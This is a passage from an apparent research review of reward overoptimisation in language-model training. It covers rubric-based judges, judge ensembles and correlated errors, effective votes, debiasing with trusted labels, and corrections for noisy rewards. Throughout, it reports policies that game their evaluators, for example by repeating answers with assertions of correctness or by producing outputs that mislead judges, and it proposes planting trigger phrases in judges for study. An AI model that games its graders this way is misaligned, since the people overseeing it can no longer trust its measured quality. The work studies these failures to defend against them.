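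This makes the HealthBench result less convincing. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards a response for including something, so a longer and less accurate response could still score well. The strong judge did reduce the harm that the panel saw when grading without the rubric. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 under the weak judge, and by 0.31 in science, compared with 1.65. But a better judge removes only the part of the fixed error that comes from the judge. The part that comes from the rubric would remain even if the judge followed the rubric perfectly.

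Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their panel could have its own biases, such as a dislike of long answers. They also did not test a rubric with more penalties, which would have shown whether the missing penalties caused the decline.

Other studies find that the content of a rubric matters. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which reversing the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered scores only gradually. An incomplete rubric may be fairly harmless if it omits some good features, but not if it fails to penalise a bad feature that increases as the policy is optimised for the other criteria.

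Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when training on a rubric has stopped working, without an outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses $o$ to each question $x$, and calculate

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, \text{rubric})\right] \text{ per token}$$

A $\Delta$ near zero means that the policy writes much the same responses without seeing the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the panel's rubric score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. $\Delta$ can detect when a policy stops getting better at following the rubric, but a policy that follows a bad rubric well would still get a good value.

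### Choosing prompts with a stronger judge

The benefit of a stronger judge is clearer in prompt optimisation, where developers can test the chosen prompts on questions with known answers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an LLM judge compares the outputs of two prompts on the same question. The system uses the results so far to decide which prompts to compare next, and regularly adds rewritten versions of the current best one. It never uses the correct answers during the search.

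Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy as a judge depended on the task. When two prompts led to different answers, it picked the correct one 89% of the time on object-tracking puzzles, 85% on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and only 59% on puzzles about geometric shapes. In a test with 20 fixed prompts, a perfect judge found the best prompt by the fourth round. The Llama judge came close to finding the best prompt on the first two tasks, but on the geometry task the prompt it put in the lead stayed between sixth and eighth place.

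Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the judge's accuracy on geometry from 59% to 87%. The system then found better prompts than a rival method that had beaten it by about five points when both used Llama. These scores are based on known answers, so a bias shared by the two judges can't explain the improvement.

Still, the weaker judge may only have needed a longer run. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and its errors are independent, the number of comparisons it needs is proportional to $1/(2a - 1)^2$. A judge that is right 59% of the time would need about 17 times as many as one that is right 87% of the time. A leading prompt that stays in the same place round after round looks more like a fixed error, but ruling out noise would take a much longer run.

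### How to tell a higher limit from a delay

On the current evidence, a stronger evaluator can raise the limit as well as delay the failure, but it does not remove the limit. With larger non-reasoning judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later. On HealthBench, the policy trained against the strong medical judge scored higher than the weak judge's policy did at its peak. Gold scores did not fall with the reasoning judges, but only because the gold judge had the same weakness. The rubric study also found a loss that would remain even with a perfect judge.

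All of these peaks depend on automated scores, most of them from language models. A better test would measure quality independently of both the training judge and the gold judge. A researcher could train copies of one policy on judges of different strength, continuing well after the judges' scores stop rising and saving checkpoints throughout. Experts would then compare each checkpoint's outputs with the original model's, without knowing which was which. Their ratings would peak higher with the stronger judge if it raises the limit, or at the same height but later if it only delays failure.

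Using judges from other companies is a partial substitute. When Wu and colleagues rescored prompts for an open-ended task with four judges from other model families, their method still scored highest with all four. Ten people also compared outputs on 20 examples where the original judge gave different scores, and on average 87% of them agreed with it. That is reasonable support for a prompt search, but 20 examples can't show whether people would still agree with the judge after a policy has trained on it for 1,000 steps. The deceptive outputs in the reasoning-judge study misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Both models are from OpenAI, so a more varied panel might have caught them.

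The test would cost less to run on problems with known answers. The training judge would grade without the reference answers, as it must on open-ended tasks, while an exact checker used them to measure the policy's progress. A policy that misled the judge would not score any higher with the checker. The result might not apply to essays or medical advice, where people would still have to read the outputs, and people can also give high marks to a persuasive answer that is wrong.

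## Whether ensembles of evaluators raise the limit

Averaging repeated scores from one evaluator reduces the noise that varies from one scoring to the next, but not the evaluator's fixed error. Averaging scores from different evaluators can reduce the fixed error too, because an output that one evaluator overrates may not be overrated by the others. If nine evaluators make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in their average is a third as large.

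An ensemble of evaluators has a second possible advantage. Its members usually agree on familiar outputs. On unfamiliar outputs they have to extrapolate and may do so differently, so a wide spread of scores is a warning that none of them is reliable. The developer can then reduce the reward for those outputs. Both advantages depend on the evaluators making different mistakes.

### Ways to combine scores

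Suppose five reward models score four answers. The table compares four ways to combine their scores.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scored correctly | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B, overrated by one | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C, underrated by one | 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
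| D, overrated by all | 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean works well against many small errors, but one very large error can distort it, as with answer B. The median ignores a single extreme score. The minimum is high only if every evaluator gives a high score, so the policy has to fool all of them. Subtracting the standard deviation (or the variance, in some versions) from the mean penalises disagreement. Both pessimistic rules reject answer B but also rank answer C below answer A, although C is better, and none of the rules catches answer D.

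Pessimistic scoring, such as taking the judges' minimum score instead of their mean, matters more in training than in grading a fixed set of answers, because a policy can combine exploits. Suppose nine judges rate an answer equally, but each adds 0.5 points for a different phrase. Each phrase raises the mean by about 0.06, so a policy rewarded on the mean can learn the phrases one by one and gain 0.5 points in total. The minimum doesn't rise until the answer contains all nine phrases, so a policy rewarded on the minimum gains nothing from learning the first eight.

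The minimum and the median make sense only if the evaluators use the same scale. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so one model's scores may all be about three points lower than the others', and the minimum may then just be that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

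WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The originals normally have to start from the same pretrained model, because separately pretrained networks organise what they learn differently and their parameters don't correspond. The combined model gives only one score, so developers can't use disagreement between models as a warning that the score may be wrong.

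### Effective votes

Correlated errors limit how much averaging can help. Suppose that $k$ evaluators have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and that the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The variance of the sum of their errors contains $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

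Extra evaluators shrink only the second term. With $n$ independent evaluators, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the ensemble is worth this many independent evaluators:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This number of effective votes can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges give about 2.2 effective votes, a hundred give about 2.5, and the limit is about 2.6. If these were errors in numerical scores, averaging nine judges would reduce the standard deviation of the error by about a third, compared with two-thirds if the errors were independent.

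Ensembles improve best-of-n modestly. In the earlier example with equal variance in quality and error, picking the best of 16 outputs raised quality by 1.25 standard deviations with one evaluator and 1.77 with a perfect one. Nine evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 would raise it by 1.47, and an unlimited number by 1.50. Errors like these impose no ceiling even with one evaluator, so an ensemble only increases the gain from a given number of samples.

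Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derived a guarantee for errors whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. If the average error has variance $v$, the output that scores highest among $K$ candidates is worse than the best candidate, on average, by at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

With nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.39, a developer could search more than 400 candidates under the same guarantee that one judge provides for 16. The guarantee also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain as well behaved after each round. A policy that has learned to trigger a particular error breaks this condition.

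### Errors that cause no disagreement

Disagreement reveals only the errors that evaluators don't share. Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u$. Afrin and Shihab show that

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{k} \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the evaluators' scores for one output. The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula at all. For example, nine judges with a shared variance of 0.9 and an independent variance of 0.1 have an average disagreement of only 0.09, but the variance of their average error is 0.91. Nine judges with an independent variance of 1 and no shared error disagree ten times as much, but the variance of their average error is only 0.11. A developer who preferred the judges that agreed would choose the worse ensemble.

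Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. If every judge wrongly gives long answers two extra points, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers were two points better. Telling these cases apart requires outside information about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct.

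The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the 2.2 effective votes calculated above. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, allowing for how much people had disagreed about each item. A majority vote of the simulated judges was right on 94.0% of the items, 22 points more than the real judges achieved. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

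On two similar tasks, the majority vote was 14.0 and 7.6 points less accurate than independent voting would have been, and the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the number of effective votes to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using Dawid-Skene, a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error pattern without knowing the right answers. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

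However, people often disagree about the answers to these three tasks. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, the study treats every judge that chooses the second label as wrong, and judges that agree on it appear to share an error. Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent result for numerical scores, where random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If the true correlation between judges' errors is 0.2 and each judge's error variance is 1, reference noise with a variance of 0.3 raises the measured correlation to 0.38.

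Disputed labels probably don't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, they were worth 2.0 votes. Their majority vote scored 92.7% there, while the best single judge scored 95.5%.

An ensemble with few effective votes can still be useful. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average in the main task, so the majority vote was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge. A developer needs trusted labels to know which judge is best, and without them the ensemble is the safer choice. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge.

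### Stronger judges share more errors

How strongly judges' errors are correlated depends on the judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges on RewardBench, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes, even though they come from different companies.

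Choosing judges to maximise effective votes can lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones and got 3.8 effective votes. A majority vote among all eleven was right on 91.5% of RewardBench comparisons, while the three frontier models alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the frontier models had a smaller lead in accuracy over the small ones, and the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

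Shared errors also affect the keep-if-better loops discussed earlier. If ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 each compare 100 pairs of outputs, their 1,000 votes contain about as much information as 350 independent ones. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that a test treating every vote as independent showed a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that counted each pair once showed none.

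The average correlation between pairs of judges can fall even as the group's decisions get worse, because an average can hide that some judges make the same mistakes. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on comparisons where the judges most influenced by answer order already favoured the wrong output. Reversing 20% of all labels lowered the correlation among the judges' votes from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the apparent number of effective votes from 3.4 to 6.0. But among the comparisons with the strongest agreement, the majority was wrong 21% of the time.

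### Removing a shared error

The limit of $1/\rho$ applies when every evaluator has equal weight. Unequal weights can sometimes remove a shared error. Suppose judge 1 gives long answers one extra point and judge 2 gives them two. Doubling judge 1's score and subtracting judge 2's cancels the bonus and leaves the true quality, even though the two judges' errors are perfectly correlated. This weighting increases any independent noise, and it works only if the developer knows how strongly each judge responds to length.

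In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyze how judges' scores vary together to try to separate direct links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. One version of their method assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality and that weaker ones, such as length or style, are biases. It then weights the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality factor. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

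This result is more encouraging than Kohli's argument that such methods face the same limit, though Kohli didn't test CARE. The 26.8% figure is the largest reduction, not the average, and the benchmarks contain fixed sets of answers. CARE's main assumption might fail during training. If a policy's answers have become similar in quality but still differ in how much they exploit a bias the evaluators share, that bias could be the strongest factor, and CARE would then reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when this assumption is in doubt.

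### Training with several reward models

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold-evaluator design and concluded that ensembles work well against overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human judgments of summaries and of a chatbot's answers, and on labels of whether one text supports another. They pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models from separate pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

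Different pretraining made the reward models more diverse. When two of them chose the best of 16 summaries or chatbot answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. This diversity improved the results. When the largest reward models were used to choose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. In reinforcement learning, gold scores often fell with single reward models but rarely with the more diverse ensembles.

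The choice of rule mattered less than the diversity of the ensemble. The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and the minimum was generally worse. The more pessimistic rules had a slight advantage only with smaller reward models on the summary task.

Even the most diverse ensembles failed when their members shared a bias. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers were lists, but after training, about half of the policy's answers were. Training for overall quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and less specific. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so differences between their scores gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's outputs moved so far from the reward models' training data that all the reward models extrapolated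 in the same wrong way.

The different labels help explain why the two studies disagree. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold reward model itself, so their study could not detect a bias that passed from the labels to every ensemble member. The human comparisons in the later study contained such biases, including a slight preference for longer summaries. The members in the earlier study also shared their pretraining, but that should have weakened the ensembles, so it can't explain the study's better results.

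The choice of gold evaluator affected the results even within the later study. The main gold evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, more of the reinforcement learning runs showed a decline.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared several of these methods using small reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. Their own method trains specialised copies of parts of one reward model and merges them into a single network. During PPO, it generally led to higher gold scores than WARM or four-model ensembles that used the mean score, the minimum score or a variance penalty, but its gold score still fell after peaking.

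This is weak evidence for preferring one method over another. The gold evaluator was again trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their biases. The reward models were also inaccurate. In separate tests, even the best merged version picked the answer people preferred only 58% to 61% of the time.

### Training with several judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble of language-model evaluators on school mathematics, where they could check the policy's true accuracy. They asked each evaluator whether an answer was correct, without showing it the reference answer, and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. When Qwen3-4B-Base was both the policy and the only evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In longer training, accuracy collapsed while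 the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and assert that the answer must be correct.

The ensemble consisted of the policy and unchanged copies of three other models (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). Averaging the four rewards made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run. The policy learned to write in ways that led most of the evaluators to rate wrong solutions as correct.

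Averaging logarithms is already fairly pessimistic. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.31. A single very low probability therefore lowers the reward a lot, so the collapse suggests that no evaluator consistently gave "Yes" a very low probability.

This result comes from only one small policy on one kind of problem. The evaluators were also small, and one of them was changing as the policy trained. SmolLM3 had also led to a decline when it was the only evaluator. A group of stronger or more varied evaluators might have delayed or prevented the collapse.

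### What the ensembling theorem assumes

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging many reward models can remove the damage from their errors. Their theorem assumes that all rewards are bounded and that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs. It also assumes that, for every output, the average score over that distribution equals the true reward. As the number of models $n$ grows, the true reward of a policy optimised for their mean score, with a fixed KL penalty, approaches what it would have been if the policy had been trained on the true reward itself. The gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

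The proof first bounds the loss in true reward. For a given KL penalty, the loss is at most a constant times the typical size of the proxy's error on the starting policy's outputs. Second, if the reward models' errors are independent and average zero, the typical error of the mean of $n$ models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Using four times as many reward models therefore halves the bound on the loss.

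Independence is fairly easy to arrange, since a developer can repeat training with different random seeds. Making the scores right on average is harder, because a bias in the human comparisons, such as a preference for length, will probably affect every run. The mean then converges on the true reward plus this shared bias, and the policy learns to increase both. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the typical error of the mean never falls below 62% of a single model's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say they leave systematic bias to future work. Their theorem supports using ensembles to reduce errors from random variation between training runs, but not errors that come from the data.

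### Training on evaluators with known correlation

None of these training studies measured how strongly the evaluators' errors were correlated, so they can't show whether less correlation raises the peak in true quality or only delays the decline. Researchers could control the correlation directly by planting a trigger phrase in each of nine otherwise accurate mathematics judges, so that each judge accepts any answer containing its phrase. All nine judges would share a phrase in one run, groups of three would share a phrase in another, and each judge would have its own in a third. If the phrases were equally common at the start of training, each judge would begin every run with the same error rate, and only the overlap between the judges' errors would differ.

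As in the test proposed for stronger judges, an exact checker would show whether accuracy peaks higher in the runs with less overlap or just peaks later. The experiment should also include one larger judge that takes as much compute to run as the nine together, because a larger judge can also raise the peak.

Planted phrases might be easier to learn than real biases, so the researchers would also need to repeat the test with ordinary judges. They should measure the correlation between the judges' mistakes on the policy's own outputs throughout training, because judges that make different mistakes on ordinary answers might share the mistakes the policy learns to exploit.

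On open-ended tasks, errors in the reference ratings could make the judges look more correlated than they are. Afrin and Shihab propose using two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the ensemble. They measure each judge's errors against both references and calculate the covariance between the two sets of errors. Noise that affects only one reference then averages out, leaving an estimate of the errors the judges share.

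## Whether debiasing and trusted labels raise the limit

A developer can't detect an error that every judge shares from the judges' scores alone, but can find it by comparing some of those scores with trusted labels. A trusted label is a verdict from a source the developer believes, such as an expert or an exact checker. Labelling every output would cost too much, so developers need to know how much a few labels can help.

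Whether debiasing and trusted labels raise the limit depends on what they are used for. A developer may want to measure how good a policy really is, correct the rewards it trains on, or remove one known bias, such as a preference for long answers. A method that works for one of these purposes may be useless for the others.

### Correcting an average score

Suppose a judge accepts 72% of a policy's 10,000 outputs. Experts label a random 200 of them and find that 66% are right, while the judge accepted 75% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is about 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 63%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives estimates that are right on average whatever errors the judge makes, because the labelled outputs are a random sample.

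With a poor judge, though, the correction can add more uncertainty than it removes. A weighted version avoids this:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average trusted label, and the two $\bar{s}$ terms are the judge's averages over all outputs and over the labelled ones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction above, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's verdict and the trusted label. With unlimited judge scores and the best $\lambda$, the variance is $1 - r^2$ times that of the labels alone, so $n$ labels are worth

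$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

At $r = 0.6$, 500 labels are worth about 780, and at $r = 0.9$ they are worth about 2,600. More judge scores can't raise these numbers, because only the labels provide information about the judge's bias.

A developer also has to estimate $\lambda$, usually from the same labels, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2026) examines the claim that PPI++, a popular weighted method, never does worse than the labels alone. If scores and labels were normally distributed, their correlation would have to be above 0.19 for the method to be worth using with 30 labels, but only above 0.045 with 500.

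### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, bounded how many trusted labels this correction can save when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge. They assume yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of trusted labels. If the judge agrees with the trusted label at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then $r^2$ is at most 0.5, so debiasing saves at most half of the labels. They also proved that no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box does better.

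High agreement with trusted labels does not make a judge informative. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the trusted labels 90% of the time but provides no information. The most useful judge with the same agreement rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Its $r^2$ is 0.44, so each trusted label used with this judge is worth 1.8 labels used alone.

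In practice, debiasing usually saved fewer labels. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, a trusted label combined with the judge was worth more than two labels used alone only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The bound is looser for a better judge. If the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the evaluated model's mistakes, a trusted label can be worth up to $2/\epsilon$ labels, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could raise its value to 20. Large savings are therefore possible when an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

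An uncorrected judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and grades other models by whether they agree with it. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 10 more. A matches the judge on 95 questions and B on only 90, so the judge ranks the worse model first. Dorner and colleagues proved that the entire ranking is reversed whenever every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right.

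The theorem limits how efficiently a developer can measure a policy, but it doesn't limit how good the policy can become. Training against a judge that makes many random errors can still produce a policy more accurate than the judge, provided J is positive.

The corrected average cannot serve as a reward either. It shows that the judge's scores are 9 points too high on average, but not which outputs the judge overrated. Subtracting 9 points from every reward would not change the differences between outputs' rewards, so GRPO would compute the same advantages.

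The correction is useful for decisions about whole versions of a model, such as which checkpoint to keep. If it makes each trusted label as informative as two, the smallest gain a developer can detect shrinks by about 30%. That can help locate the peak in true quality, but it doesn't raise the peak. Each checkpoint also needs new labels, because the judge's bias changes as the policy's outputs change.

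### Correcting the rewards

To correct a training signal, a developer has to adjust the reward for each output. With random errors, the average reward is $\text{FPR} + J r^*$, and solving for the true verdict $r^*$ gives the backward correction:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of right ones, then $J = 0.7$. An accepted output gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. On average, a right output then gets $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ and a wrong output gets 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

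Dividing by J makes each individual reward noisier. For right outputs, the variance is $\text{FNR}(1 - \text{FNR})/J^2$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.57 in this example. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, J is 0.1, the two rewards become 6 and −4, and the standard deviation is 5. Telling right outputs from wrong ones as reliably as before then takes about 77 times as many outputs.

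Cai and colleagues propose a forward correction that avoids the division and requires the developer to know only the false negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the usual update for an output by FNR if the verifier accepted the output, and by FNR − 1 if the verifier rejected it. With an FNR of 20%, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right output then has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong one has an average weight of $-J$. Training therefore makes wrong outputs less probable, which leaves more probability for right ones.

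Neither correction fits directly into GRPO, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which cancels any fixed shift or positive rescaling. The backward correction is such a change, so ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages with or without it. Cai and colleagues instead pass the corrected values straight to the update. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors and divide by that.

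The algebra also shows that the corrections can add little. The forward weights equal the raw rewards minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update in basic policy-gradient training. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. At $J = 0.7$, a developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate by 43% and cutting the KL penalty by 30%.

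When errors are random, the uncorrected update for each problem points in the right direction on average. A correction can restore the update's size and, in GRPO, the balance between problems. For example, the 95%/10% verifier shrinks GRPO's update to about three quarters of its clean size on a problem that the policy gets right 20% of the time and, by El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, to 36% on a problem that the policy gets right 99% of the time. With a fixed KL penalty, restoring the size raises the accuracy at which training settles, but it doesn't give the policy new information about which outputs are right.

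### How much the corrections gained

El Mansouri and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train small models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in percent, first without the backward correction and then with it.

| Source of reward errors | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| Random flips | 0.7 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
| Random flips | 0.1 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |
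| AceMath-7B reward model | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| Llama-based reward model | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |

The correction helped in every case, though at $J = 0.1$ most of the loss remained. On programming problems with a much worse reward model, it added 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

Some of these gains probably have little to do with removing errors. With the milder random flips, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on perfect rewards by 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise. Stronger updates relative to the KL penalty are at least as plausible an explanation. Training on perfect rewards with the same multiplier would help to separate the two.

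Another of their tests shows roughly how much results vary randomly between runs. They added the backward correction to ordinary GRPO but kept the usual division by the standard deviation, a combination that should change nothing. On one reward model, accuracy was 3.65 points lower with the correction than without it. The full correction gained only 2.65 points on that reward model, so a single comparison of this kind is weak evidence.

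The correction also depends on good estimates of the error rates. To estimate them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. They therefore measured the false positive rate on artificial mistakes rather than the policy's own. Even for artificial mistakes, their theory guarantees only that the estimate of J is within about 0.11 of the true value.

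Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker to grade every answer and estimated its false negative rate during training by having the small TinyV model re-examine a random sample of the answers it rejected. Across four models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 43.1%.

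A comparison in the same experiment makes the source of the gain less clear. When TinyV's judgments replaced the rule-based checker's rejections, more right answers earned a reward, but three of the four models ended up worse than with the rule-based checker alone. Using the same judgments only to set the update weights improved all four. TinyV may have accepted too many wrong answers. Much of the gain may also have come from the change in weighting rather than from a more accurate signal.

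The corrections helped most in Cai and colleagues' artificial case with format-dependent errors. Uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Accuracy rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and to 31.9% with the forward one. J was positive in both kinds of format, so the theory of random errors predicts that accuracy would improve slowly without a correction rather than fall. Part of the large difference may therefore come from removing GRPO's normalisation. A run with uncorrected rewards and the same unnormalised update would show how much.

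### Errors that a known rate does not fix

These corrections assume that the verifier's error rate is about the same for all wrong outputs. Wrong reference answers that match the model's mistakes break this assumption. Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers to a question are right, 30% give one common wrong answer, and the answer key contains that wrong answer. The verifier rejects every right answer and accepts 43% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.43 for this question. If J is 0.7 over the whole dataset, the backward correction only multiplies the misleading signal by 1.43.

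Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, so Zhu and Kang's results with such labels probably understate the harm. To repair the rewards, a developer would need to know which questions have bad answer keys, and an average error rate does not identify them.

Exploitable errors cause the same problem during training. If a checker accepts every output with a certain phrase, a correction based on its starting false positive rate soon becomes outdated. Updating the rate doesn't help much, because outputs with the phrase still receive more reward than the average wrong output.

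### Cleaning preference labels

Reward models learn from comparisons, so they need a different correction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that a share $\eta$ of the preference labels are flipped at random. If the reward model puts the labelled winner ahead by $\Delta$, their loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

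Setting $a = 0$ gives the ordinary loss. With 20% of labels flipped, the ordinary loss trains a reward model to predict that even a clearly better answer wins only 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39. The new loss accounts for the flipped 20%, so the lead can keep growing. It also gives almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the reward model, whereas the ordinary loss gives them the most weight.

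Wang and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 20 outputs, and GPT-5 compared that choice with the original model's output. For Llama-3.2-3B on summarisation, the new loss raised the win rate from 79.4% to 82.8% on the original data, and from 69.1% to 77.5% after the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. A version for DPO raised the same model's average win rate from 71.4% to 85.9%, although a rival method reached 85.3%.

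The loss should therefore help when many labels are wrong by chance. Best-of-20 sampling applies too little optimisation pressure to show whether the loss prevents overoptimisation, and a GPT-5 judge may share some of the annotators' preferences.

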